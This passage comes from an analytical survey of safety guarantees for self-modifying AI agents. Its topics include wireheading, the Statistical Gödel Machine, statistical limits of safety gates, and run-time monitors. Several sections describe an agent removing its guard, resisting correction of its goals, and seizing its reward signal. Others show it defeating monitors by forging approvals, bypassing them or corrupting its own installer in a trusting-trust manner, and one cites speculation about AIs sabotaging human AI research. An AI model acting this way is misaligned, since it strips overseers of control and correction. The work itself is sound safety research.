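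One small tolerance at the start is enough to cause this failure, without errors accumulating over many rewrites. A fixed program could also behave well for 66 days and then fail, but not if it had to stay within ε of the best choice every day. The first version in the construction meets that daily standard, but its replacements don't, and the standard doesn't require it to choose replacements that do.

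The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. An ε-optimizer with these numbers could lose everything on the second day after a one-in-a-thousand observation, because the expected loss would be only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

Inaccurate knowledge does less damage than poor optimisation. Tětek and colleagues show that if the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 0.2 in this example. If its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to one percentage point instead, the bound is about 1.65. Neither bound grows with time, because the agent's knowledge is nearly correct and it keeps rejecting changes that look worse. But a bound of 0.2 still allows a 2% chance of losing all 10.

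These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They also assume that no human can correct the agent. They leave open what happens to an agent with a finite life and no discounting, but their argument seems to give a better result in that case. The agent would give a late loss full weight from the start, so the expected size of that loss could never exceed ε. A designer who wants to rely on the agent's goals therefore has some reason to limit its lifetime instead of discounting its future.

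### Entering the state by mistake

An agent that dislikes D has a reason to look for danger in a proposed change, but the dislike doesn't help it find that danger. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves in detail before they change anything. The limits on any general test and the Löbian obstacle apply to that study too.

Some agents would not consider how an action might change their own behaviour. In the table, the ignorant scheduler values its guard exactly as much as the realistic one does, but it may still make the rewrite because it predicts no change in its own behaviour. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. They count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as having modified itself, even though its plans need not have represented the collision as self-modification.

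Someone else may also change the agent's goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because in its model only the agent can change its own utility function.

### A state that is bad only for others

Now suppose that the scheduler's utility is the share of requests it meets, and that the guard blocks a tenth of them. Losing the guard would raise that utility, so a realistic scheduler would foresee this and remove the guard if it could. Goal preservation would then make matters worse, because the scheduler would also resist any attempt to change its goals so that it valued the guard.

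Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. Their realistic agent resists correction if its designers specified its utility function wrongly. If the designers meant it to keep learning what to value, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also drop the exploration they built in to keep it from settling on a false picture of the world. In each case the agent removes a safeguard because the safeguard lowers its expected utility, just as the scheduler removes its guard.

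Designers could write D into the utility function as something bad, but this works only as well as they describe D. Omohundro discusses designers who try to stop a system from improving itself by giving it a revulsion against changing its own code. He replies that the system could build a separate agent to run the improved program, or add a layer on top of its code and change only that layer. Likewise, a scheduler whose utility function penalized the absence of the guard's call from its own source could start a second scheduler that never had the call.

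### Goals tied to a signal

Many agents pursue a signal, such as an external reward, instead of the outcome it is supposed to measure. Suppose the scheduler's utility is the number on a dial, which normally shows 0.8 when the guard works and requests go well. The scheduler discovers that it can lock the dial at 1 and then switch the guard off. Leaving the dial alone is worth 8 under the realistic valuation, while locking it is worth 10.

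So the agent that refused to rewrite its utility function would still seize the signal, because both choices best serve its present goals. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule this out. Their chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins. They reserve the word *wireheading* for such tampering. The term comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button and ignored food.

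Omohundro's chess robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, a routine that keeps adding one will do better than any amount of chess. Omohundro thinks the problem disappears if designers state the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That removes the incentive to inflate the count, but the agent still has to learn about the world through its inputs, and a false reading could lead it to believe that the guard works. Moser and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the gate in a self-improvement loop, where a proposer that can anticipate the gate's verdict can optimise for it instead of for better successors.

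### Declining to improve

An agent that wants to preserve its goals may also stop changing itself. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable successor could threaten the agent that built it for the same reasons that advanced AI could threaten people. The successor might have different goals, compete for the same resources, and destroy its predecessor to protect itself.

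In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can hand its exact utility function to its successor. Salib doubts that a trained network could do this, because training often gives a network goals that differ from the objective its designers wrote down. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests and always supplied fewer keys than chests. When they later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting all the keys, including those it had no use for.

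An agent trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a better successor on the same objective, that successor might come to value casting metal instead, which the first agent would count as a failure. The first agent couldn't copy its own goals across, since they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret. An exact copy might not help either, because if the goal is "the metal that I bend", each copy would value only the metal it bends itself. Salib adds that a successor whose values had drifted would not want to change back, so its wish to preserve its goals would then keep the error in place.

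Whether an agent declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order of the abilities | What the agent does, according to Salib |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Starts improving, then stops until it can align successors |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause |
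| Recognise first, then the others in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib considers "recognise, improve, align" by far the most likely order. To recognise the risk, an agent only has to understand that it has goals and that a successor might have different ones. He argues that to improve itself deliberately, it needs both that understanding and expertise in machine learning. Alignment should come last because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. His evidence comes from the time of GPT-4, which could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine-learning research.

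The weak step is the claim that an agent must understand its own goals to improve itself. A loop that generates code changes and keeps those with higher benchmark scores can improve an agent without that understanding. Salib calls such tools a serious danger but sets them aside when people use them to improve AI. The self-editing agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* looks closer to such a loop than to the deliberating agent he has in mind.

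Salib also accepts that competition could push agents to improve themselves against their individual interests. He thinks they might cooperate to prevent this, perhaps by showing each other their code. They might also sabotage human research on more capable AI by corrupting data or damaging hardware. Few people would consider such sabotage safe, even if it kept every agent's goals intact.

Salib's argument supports a promise about D less than its conclusion suggests. An agent that never modifies itself can't enter D through a self-modification. But Salib's reason for refusing applies to a much more capable successor with different goals, and it gives an agent little reason to refuse a small patch that makes its planner faster. A small patch can disable a guard, as Apple's repeated "goto fail" line did.

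## How small risks add up over many self-modifications

A single patch may carry very little risk, but a self-modifying agent can install thousands. Suppose each patch to the scheduler has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to the dangerous state D. The probability that the scheduler avoids D through 1,000 patches is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so the chance that it enters D at least once is about 63%. That chance is 9.5% after 100 patches and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

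Risks add up this way only if they are independent. Suppose the scheduler instead uses the fixed wrapper, whose single proof covers every planner, and there is a 0.1% chance that the proof contains a mistake. The risk from that mistake is still 0.1% after 1,000 planners, because they all rely on the same proof. An agent that tests each planner separately has a new chance to be wrong every time.

### Why the risks must shrink

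Let r_t be the chance that change t leads to D, given that no earlier change has. The chance of surviving T changes is

(1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × ... × (1 − r_T),

which is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the risks so far. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of never entering D is zero.

Risks can shrink at every step and still have an infinite sum. If r_t = 1/(t + 1), the agent's chance of staying out of D through step T is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If r_t = 1/(t + 1)², the risks add up to only about 0.64, and the chance is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which never falls below one half. In general, the agent has some chance of staying out of D forever exactly when the sum of the risks is finite and no single risk is 100%.

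A designer will usually want better odds than one half, and can use the *union bound* to get them. Let N be the number of changes that go wrong. Whenever anything goes wrong, N is at least 1, so the probability that something goes wrong is at most the average value of N. That average is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If the probabilities add up to 5%, the chance that any change ever goes wrong is at most 5%.

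### Spending a budget of 5%

One way to divide 5% among infinitely many changes is to make the allowance for change t proportional to 1/t². The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, so the allowance is 0.05 × 6/(π²t²), or about 0.03/t². How much testing this requires depends on what the tests have to show.

| Change | Allowed risk | Failure-free trials to rule out a rare failure | Comparisons to confirm an average gain of 0.1 |
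|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 in 100 | 12 | 700 |
| 10th | 3 in 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 100th | 3 in a million | 121,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000th | 3 in 100 million | 12 million | 3,500 |

The third column is for a planner that enters D with some unknown probability q, both in each trial and in real service. The chance that it passes n trials and then fails in service is (1 − q)^n × q. Whatever q is, this chance is at most about 0.37/n, so an allowance of 3 in a million requires about 121,000 trials. Each trial has to reproduce the planner's whole period of service. If the scheduler keeps a planner for a week, the hundredth change needs 121,000 simulated weeks, or more than 2,000 years.

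The last column covers tests of whether a new planner does better on average than the old one. Each comparison gives a difference between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, an observed gain of 0.1 is convincing at error level δ after about 200 × ln(1/δ) comparisons. Because of the logarithm, cutting the allowed error a hundredfold adds only about 900 comparisons, whereas it multiplies the number of trials needed to test for the rare failure by a hundred. Statistical tests therefore remain practical under a shrinking error budget when the question is about an average, but soon become impractical when the question is whether a planner will ever do something rare.

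### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proofs of the original Gödel machine with statistical tests. They have revised it substantially since first describing it in October 2025. The latest version handles a proposed change as follows.

1. A cheap screening test compares the change with the current version.
2. If the change looks promising, the machine fixes the candidate, the current version and the test, and only then draws fresh data for a confirmation test.
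3. The k-th confirmation test may wrongly pass a useless change with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)), where δ is the budget for the machine's whole life. A test uses up its share even if the change fails.
4. The machine installs the change if it passes.

The kth confirmation may use 1/(k(k + 1)) of the risk budget. With a budget of 5%, the first may use 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Over infinitely many confirmations, the shares add up to exactly 5%, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel. Proposals that fail the screening use none of the budget.

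The agent needs fresh data to retest a change that looked good in screening. If it screens 100 useless changes, the best will probably look good by luck, and retesting it on the same data would repeat that luck.

One of the confirmation tests works like a series of bets. The machine starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the candidate beats the current version and by 0.8 whenever it loses. The candidate passes if the stake reaches 1/α, which is 2,200 for the tenth confirmation. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In the same way, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 100.

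The union bound then gives at most a 5% chance that the machine ever installs a change that fails to improve the stated objective. This holds over any number of rounds, even if each proposal depends on everything that happened before. But the guarantee is about an average, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not limit rare catastrophic losses. If the objective ignores the guard, a planner that disables the guard can also count as an improvement.

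### What the experiments found

In the clearest experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which the machine chose how finely to divide an interval when computing 36 integrals. When the machine installed every change that passed the screening, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one harmful change. With the confirmation tests, no run did, but the process required 8.9 times as many comparisons. Finding no errors in 2,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%.

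The shared budget itself had no measurable benefit. A simpler rule that tested each change at a fixed 5% level also made no errors, reached a slightly better result and used fewer resources. When the integrals had to be ten times more accurate, even screening alone made no errors.

A second set of simulations did show a difference between the two rules. Over 40 rounds, the shared budget let a non-improving change through in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the fixed level. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones. But the shared budget also accepted fewer useful changes. When the largest available improvements were 0.1, it accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with about 1.3 for the fixed level.

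The later tests are strict, which explains part of this loss. With at most 512 observations, the tenth confirmation detects a real gain of 0.1 only 4.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues calculate that no valid test at that significance level could detect it more than 14.6% of the time with the same data.

They also ran the machine on an actual image classifier. The machine accepted a lower learning rate, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation data. It then rejected a second change that had gained 0.4 points in development but lost a fraction of a point in confirmation. This shows that the procedure runs from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate over a lifetime.

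The first version of the paper counted a gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, as a certified success. The latest version reports a gain of 1.5 points for properly matched pairs and attributes the earlier figure to a different baseline. It also withdraws two other successes because the error bounds shown for them never supported acceptance.

### Fewer false acceptances, fewer useful ones

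Wu and colleagues prove that a machine of this kind will eventually stop accepting changes if each test uses a limited number of win-or-lose observations and the error levels have a finite sum. With 512 observations per test, their bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2^512 times the budget, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, derives a much tighter limit for gates that classify changes by their measurable features. Let δ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and u the probability that it accepts a safe one. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that wherever safe changes can fall, unsafe ones can fall too. Then

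u ≤ C × δ^β,

where β is below 1 and C depends on how different the two groups are. If the gate becomes stricter, it also has to reject more safe changes.

In the standard example, each change has a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of the same width, with their centres one standard deviation apart. The best gate accepts every change whose score is beyond some threshold. If the threshold lets through 5% of unsafe changes, the gate accepts 26% of safe ones, but if it lets through only one unsafe change in a million, the gate accepts just 87 safe changes in a million.

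For these curves, one valid choice is β = 2/3 and C = 2.72. If the 5% budget is divided in proportion to 1/t², the upper limit on u falls in proportion to t^(−4/3) and sums to about 0.95 over all t. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would therefore accept fewer than one of them on average, however long it ran.

Scrivens proves that the expected number of useful changes accepted is finite whenever δ falls at least as fast as 1/t^p for some p above 1. A gate can accept infinitely many useful changes if δ falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, as with 1/(t × (ln t)²). At the millionth change, that schedule allows about 5,000 times as much risk as 1/t². Even so, the number of useful changes accepted grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of proposals.

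### A million changes

For a limited number of changes, Scrivens calculates the most any classifier can achieve. With a million changes, a total budget of 1 and the bell curves one standard deviation apart, the best plan gives each change an equal allowance of one in a million. If every proposal is safe, the gate then accepts about 87 of them. Increasing the number of changes from 10,000 to a million raises the maximum only from about 33 to 87.

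A budget of 1 gives very little safety. If every proposal were unsafe, a million independent risks of one in a million would give a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance, the same as in the opening example. Lowering the budget to 5% reduces the maximum from 87 to about 8.

Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only after establishing that it is safe. Scrivens gets the 500,000 by assuming that the verifier accepts half of the safe changes it sees. The comparison shows how much a designer would gain from such a verifier, but it isn't evidence that one exists for a given agent.

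The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its wording is sometimes too strong. It describes a system as "almost surely safe" if its false-acceptance rates have a finite sum. In probability theory, that phrase means safe with probability 1, but a finite sum gives only a positive probability of safety. In the earlier example with risks of 1/(t + 1)², that probability is 1/2. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), states this correctly.

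In the companion paper, Scrivens tests 18 classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. None of them keeps the total risk finite while allowing useful changes indefinitely. Most of these failures were certain in advance, because a classifier that never becomes stricter makes errors at a constant rate, so its total risk grows without limit. One classifier that was retrained along the way failed differently, by rejecting every change after step 42.

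### A ball of safe parameters

The verifier that Scrivens proposes draws a ball of radius m/L around a version of the network already known to be safe. The *margin* m is how far the safe version is from violating the safety condition, such as the closest its robot comes to an obstacle. The *Lipschitz constant* L is an upper limit on how much that distance can shrink when the parameters move by one unit. A change shorter than m/L cannot use up the whole margin, so every version inside the ball is safe. The gate only has to measure how far the new parameters are from the centre.

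This gate is also a yes-or-no rule applied to the parameters, so the theorem would apply to it if the overlap assumption held, but no unsafe change lies inside the ball. A classifier restricted to a region that provably contains no unsafe changes would do just as well. The important question is therefore whether someone can prove that a region contains no unsafe changes, although Scrivens presents the results as a contrast between classification and verification.

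Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and allowed 147,456 of them to change. The safety condition required the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to stay below 32.6, twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball met the condition, and 8 of 100 outside it failed.

This result depends on the value of L, which Scrivens estimated but did not prove. Scrivens moved the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplied the measured value by 5 for safety. In a space with 147,456 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to any particular one. If perplexity rose steeply in only one direction, 100 random probes would typically underestimate the slope by a factor of more than 100, and the factor of 5 would not make up for that. An agent that searches for changes could well find the steep direction,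 because it does not move at random.

The formula m/L would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, the farthest distance the probes had reached. The 50 successes inside that radius are also weak evidence by themselves, because they rule out a failure rate above 6% but not one of 3%. Low perplexity is also not safety in the ordinary sense, since a model can predict text well while its guard is switched off.

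For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens replaced the estimate of L with a proven value, so the guarantee no longer depends on the probes. It still covers only a fixed list of test scenarios, and the proven balls are tiny, with a radius of 0.00003 for the largest network.

An agent can accept any number of changes inside a ball, but they can't take it far from where it started. In one test, guided changes improved a controller by about 3% and used up 95% of the radius. To go further, the agent has to measure a new margin and L around its latest version and draw another ball there. Scrivens did this 42 times with a language model of 7.6 billion parameters and detected no violations, again with estimated constants. But each new estimate could be wrong. If each had an independent 1% chance of being too low, the chance of at least one bad ball among 42 would be 34%.

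### When every test is right and the agent still gets worse

Repeated changes can do damage even if no test ever makes an error. Moser and colleagues give an example in which a benchmark counts the tasks a program solves before a timeout, while the true score counts the tasks it solves eventually. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
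|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version solves one slow task quickly but can no longer solve another slow task at all. The gate accepts every step, correctly by its own measure, but the program ends up solving half as many tasks. A longer timeout would reveal the loss, but more data at the same timeout would not, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks.

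Small permitted losses can add up in the same way. A gate that accepts any change that lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point could let accuracy fall by ten points over ten changes. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical software in which repeated approvals of this kind gradually lower quality. Comparing each new version with the original, as well as with the previous version, would reveal the decline.

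### When conditions shift

A risk estimate depends on the conditions under which it was made. If the scheduler tests a planner on last year's requests, the result applies to next year's only if the two are similar. Self-modification makes the test conditions less likely to hold, because a new planner may attract different requests, and a later planner will run alongside tools that did not exist during the test. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's announcement of the tiling-agents paper, critics of statistical guarantees argued that these guarantees require independent trials under constant conditions, and that any change in conditions would therefore invalidate them.

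Defenders replied that some statistical methods work even when the steps depend on each other and follow different rules. These methods can use a *martingale*, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the present one.

To apply this to the scheduler, let X be a reserve between 0 and 1 that reaches 0 exactly when the agent enters D, and then stays at 0. Suppose that no change lowers the expected reserve. If the reserve starts at 0.9, its expected value is at least 0.9 at every later time. Since X is never more than 1, the probability that it is above 0 is also at least 0.9. The agent therefore has at least a 90% chance of never entering D, however many changes it makes.

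This does not remove the need for shrinking risks. Suppose that each change has a 0.1% chance of sending the reserve to 0. To keep the expected value constant, the reserve must rise by a factor of 1/0.999 whenever a change succeeds. Starting from 0.9, it can do this 105 times before the next rise would take it past 1. After that, the agent can't take another 0.1% risk. The reserve therefore acts as an error budget that limits the total chance of reaching 0 to 10%.

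Some participants in the discussion objected that the martingale condition only restates the problem, because someone still has to show that each change keeps the expected reserve from falling. The betting test in the Statistical Gödel Machine partly answers this objection. If a candidate is useless, the machine's stake can't grow on average, even when the candidate was chosen using all earlier results. The argument holds even if the rounds are dependent and the kind of proposal changes.

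The martingale reply does require that the confirmation data come from the conditions in which the new version will work. Wu and colleagues say that a change in those conditions needs a new argument about sampling, and that dividing time into periods with separate budgets does not supply one. The reply therefore refutes the claim that statistical guarantees need independent, identical trials, but the objection still applies to a planner that will meet requests unlike any in its tests.

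## What an agent can and cannot learn by monitoring itself

Tests before installation reveal little about how a planner will handle requests unlike those in the tests. A *run-time monitor* checks the planner on the requests it gets, so nobody has to predict them. If the monitor is part of the agent, the agent is monitoring itself.

Before each step, the monitor does the following.

1. It reads the agent's present state and the step that the agent is about to take.
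2. It works out which state the step would lead to.
3. If that state is not the dangerous state D, it lets the step go ahead.
4. If the state is D, it blocks the step, then stops the agent or takes a prepared fallback step.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) builds such a monitor from a *security automaton*, a simple abstract machine that runs alongside the program. The automaton receives each step as input before the program executes it. If the automaton has a transition for that input, the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program. In one example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton for this policy needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

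The scheduler could have an automaton with two states, Waiting and Approved. The automaton moves from Waiting to Approved when the guard approves an action, and back to Waiting when the scheduler executes that action. It has no transition for any other write to the calendar, so an unapproved write stops the scheduler.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, the rules that a program breaks at a particular step if it breaks them at all. His argument starts from the information a monitor has, which is the record of one run up to the present. This has three consequences:

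- The monitor must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- It can't excuse a violation because the program may make up for it later, since the program might stop before then.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

"Never enter D" meets these requirements if the monitor can recognise D, because nothing that happens later can undo having entered it. A liveness property such as "repair a damaged guard eventually" does not meet them, because the repair could still happen later in any unfinished run.

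The rule that the guard must keep its effect is harder to enforce, because the record does not include what would have happened under the opposite verdict. Schneider uses the same reasoning to explain why no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on information flowing from one variable to another. A monitor that also reads the program's text could treat "the guard has no effect" as a fact about the present state. But Schneider's automata use only checks that a computer can always finish, and no such check can decide for every program whether the guard has an effect.

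A designer can instead choose a rule that can be judged from a single run, such as the rule that the scheduler never executes an unapproved action. Monitors for information flow also enforce a substitute rule that is stricter than the original. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case a rule prevents all violations by forbidding every run. But monitors are easy to combine, because several running together enforce all their rules at once. One could watch writes to the calendar while another watches changes to the installer.

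### Four conditions, and how each can fail

A monitor can keep the agent out of D only under these conditions:

- It can read everything that determines whether the next state is D.
- Its check finishes before the step takes effect.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.
- The fallback is itself safe.

Suppose the scheduler's monitor checks every call to `execute`, but the calendar also accepts invitations by email. A planner that can send email can then fill a room by inviting the office to a meeting, without calling `execute`. The monitor's check is correct, but it never runs on the invitation. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending them, some of which may be buried deep in the program.

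If the calendar service carries out each change after two seconds unless it gets an objection, and the monitor needs three seconds to check it, the monitor will correctly identify every forbidden change, but one second too late. Checking less often would save time but leave gaps. A monitor that reads the program's whole state has to act on every machine instruction, because the counter that marks the current instruction changes each time. Designers can avoid this work by forwarding only the steps that matter to the rule, but Schneider notes that the program could then defeat the monitor by corrupting the filter that selects those steps.

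The planner could also alter the monitor. The two-state automaton for the scheduler has to store whether the guard has approved the next action. If the planner can write to that memory, it can record an approval that the guard never gave, and the monitor will let the action through, as its code requires. Schneider therefore requires isolation, meaning that the program can't write to the automaton's variables or transition rules.

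Even a monitor that works perfectly can cause harm through its fallback. The scheduler moves a meeting by deleting the old booking and then making a new one. If the monitor stops the scheduler between these steps, somebody's appointment disappears, which the monitor was meant to prevent. Stopping the program also fails when a rule limits elapsed time, as in Schneider's example that nobody may wait longer than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, stopping the program does prevent a violation.

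The monitor could replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, but one may not exist. A monitor that checks only one step ahead might let the agent into a state from which every next step, including the fallback, leads to D. It should therefore allow a step only if the next state is safe and the fallback would keep the agent safe from there on. The states that satisfy this condition form an invariant, and a designer has to prove that the fallback preserves it. In the scheduler, the monitor could save a copy of each booking before letting the agent delete it, so that the fallback can restore it.

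### Predictions that an agent can defeat

The monitor described so far predicts the result of a step that the agent has already chosen. A monitor that gave earlier warning would have to predict the choice itself. An agent can make this impossible if it learns the prediction before it acts:

```
forecast = predict(my next action)
if forecast is "disable the guard":
    carry on
else:
    disable the guard
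```

The agent always does something other than what `predict` returns. The argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but it applies even if the agent always acts within a second, so a deadline doesn't make the agent predictable. An agent can have the same effect without containing these exact lines. For example, a planner that searches for actions its monitor does not expect also uses the monitor's forecast to make that forecast wrong.

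A prediction can still be correct if the agent never learns it, for instance when an engineer runs a copy of the agent on a separate machine. A monitor that waits until the agent has committed to an action doesn't need to predict the choice. This works only if the agent can't switch to another action between the check and the execution.

Self-prediction also takes time. Suppose each step consists of c seconds of ordinary work and a prediction of the whole step, including the prediction. If the agent predicts by simulating itself in full at its normal speed, the duration T of a step must satisfy

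T = c + T,

which is impossible when c is greater than 0. The simulated agent would have to simulate itself too, and so on without end. If a simplified model could make the prediction in a tenth of the time, the equation would be T = c + T/10, and a step would take about 1.11c. An agent can therefore afford to predict itself from a summary, as long as the summary includes whatever leads to D.

### Why a part cannot record the whole

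An agent that only tried to read its present state, without predicting future ones, would face another limit. Breuer (1995) proves in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem comes from the philosophy of physics, but it covers both ordinary and quantum machines, whether their behaviour is random or deterministic.

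*Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming* (2013) outlines the proof. The whole system has more states than the observer, so the observer must be in the same state, a, in at least two different states of the whole, s and s′. A measurement of the whole is also a measurement of the observer, so its result has to agree with the observer's own state. An observer that had correctly identified s would therefore have to be in state a, and so would one that had correctly identified s′. But a can't stand for both results, so the observer can't tell s and s′ apart.

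A scheduler with 10 bits of memory, 3 of which belong to its monitor, has 2^10 = 1,024 states, while the monitor has 2^3 = 8. Each monitor state therefore occurs in 128 different scheduler states, which the monitor can't distinguish. Compression doesn't help, because eight possible records can't identify more than eight states. Even a monitor with 9 of the 10 bits couldn't distinguish two scheduler states that differ only in the remaining bit.

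This loss is harmless if the states the monitor can't tell apart are either all dangerous or all safe. Suppose one of the other seven bits records whether the planner can write to the calendar, and the scheduler is in danger exactly when that bit is 1. The monitor can copy the bit into its own memory and ignore the other six. The same is true in a computer with billions of bits, if one permission determines whether the agent is in danger.

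If the danger depends on all seven bits, the monitor can read them one at a time and keep only a running result. But the theorem is about the present state, and a bit may change after the monitor has read it. A planner could keep a forbidden routine in memory the monitor hasn't read yet, then move it to memory the monitor has already checked. To prevent this, something has to freeze the rest of the agent until the scan ends.

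The loss matters most when the dangerous state includes a failure of the monitor. Suppose the monitor displays either "safe" or "danger", and the scheduler is in state D when the monitor displays "safe" although the planner can write to the calendar. By definition, the monitor can never display "danger" in D. An engineer can easily detect D by checking both the display and the planner's write permission.

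Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses the same kind of diagonal argument that defeats the forecast above to prove that an observer can't perfectly determine whether its own observations are perfect, and so can't perfectly observe its own state. Aerts adds that real observers can still observe many properties correctly with high probability. An agent may therefore monitor itself very well, but it can't establish from its own observations that its monitoring is perfect.

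In physics, these theorems matter most when the system is the whole universe, because nobody can observe it from outside. An agent's program is only a small part of the world, so a separate system can observe it. For example, a separate recorder with 10 bits can store any of the small scheduler's 1,024 states. The record leaves out the recorder's own state, but this doesn't matter if D concerns only the scheduler.

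### Monitors that watch monitors

Yampolskiy's regress of checkers also applies to monitors, because a monitor added to check another may fail too, and even a long chain ends with a monitor that nothing checks. Aerts notes that a second observer could determine whether the first one's observations were perfect, but would face the same problem with its own observations.

Monitors that check each other can still miss a dangerous self-modification. For example, two monitors could each compare the other's code with a stored copy and stop the agent if they found a difference. But a self-modification that replaced both monitors and both copies at once would pass every comparison.

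Gumbau claims in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the regress can't end when the agent is a general AI, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be one, and so is as hard to verify as the agent. This seems right for a supervisor that has to judge everything the agent might do. But a monitor that only checks whether the guard has approved an action can be far simpler than the planner that proposed the action.

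A monitor can also be merged into the program it watches. Schneider describes tools that edit a program before it runs, inserting a check before each relevant step. He and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes for Intel processors and for the Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs. This reduces the overhead of monitoring, but as Schneider acknowledges, people then have to trust the editing tool. A self-modifying agent would also have to pass every successor through that tool, and it might have reason to rewrite the tool.

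Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how badly this can go in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack on a compiler, which translates source code into runnable form, works like this:

1. Change the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a back door, a secret password that always works.
2. Make the compiler also recognise its own source code, and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
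3. Compile this altered compiler once and install the result.
4. Remove both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so someone who read every line would find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler still puts the back door into every new login program and both changes into every new compiler.

The same attack would work on a scheduler that installs its own successors. An altered installer could add a line to each successor that skips the guard, and copy the alteration into any new installer. If the scheduler then checked its own source code, it would find the guard intact. Even a thorough and accurate check would miss the added line, which is in the installed program and not in the source.

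*Diverse double-compiling*, which David A. Wheeler described in his 2009 dissertation, is a way to detect Thompson's attack. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code. If compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A difference shows that the suspect compiler does not correspond to its source. The test requires a second compiler without the same back door, which the suspect compiler can't supply.

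### Ending the regress

A designer can end the regress by putting the monitor in the trusted core. The agent can't change the core, so no second monitor has to check the first for changes. The installer and any compiler it uses must also be in the core, or the agent could repeat Thompson's attack. A single proof about a small monitor then covers every later planner, as with the fixed wrapper.

This solution restricts self-modification, because the agent can no longer improve its monitor, even if it finds a much better one. It also makes the guarantee depend on the isolation, the proof and the hardware, all of which people have to establish from outside. A report from the planner that it has examined itself and found no danger adds nothing to that guarantee. One may still call the arrangement self-monitoring if the core counts as part of the agent.

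Monitors that the agent can rewrite are still useful, because most faults are not attempts to evade a monitor. A damaged file or a planner stuck in a loop usually leaves the monitor intact. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring and intervention as one of several layers of protection, alongside risk assessment and safe design.

### Checking an answer instead of a program

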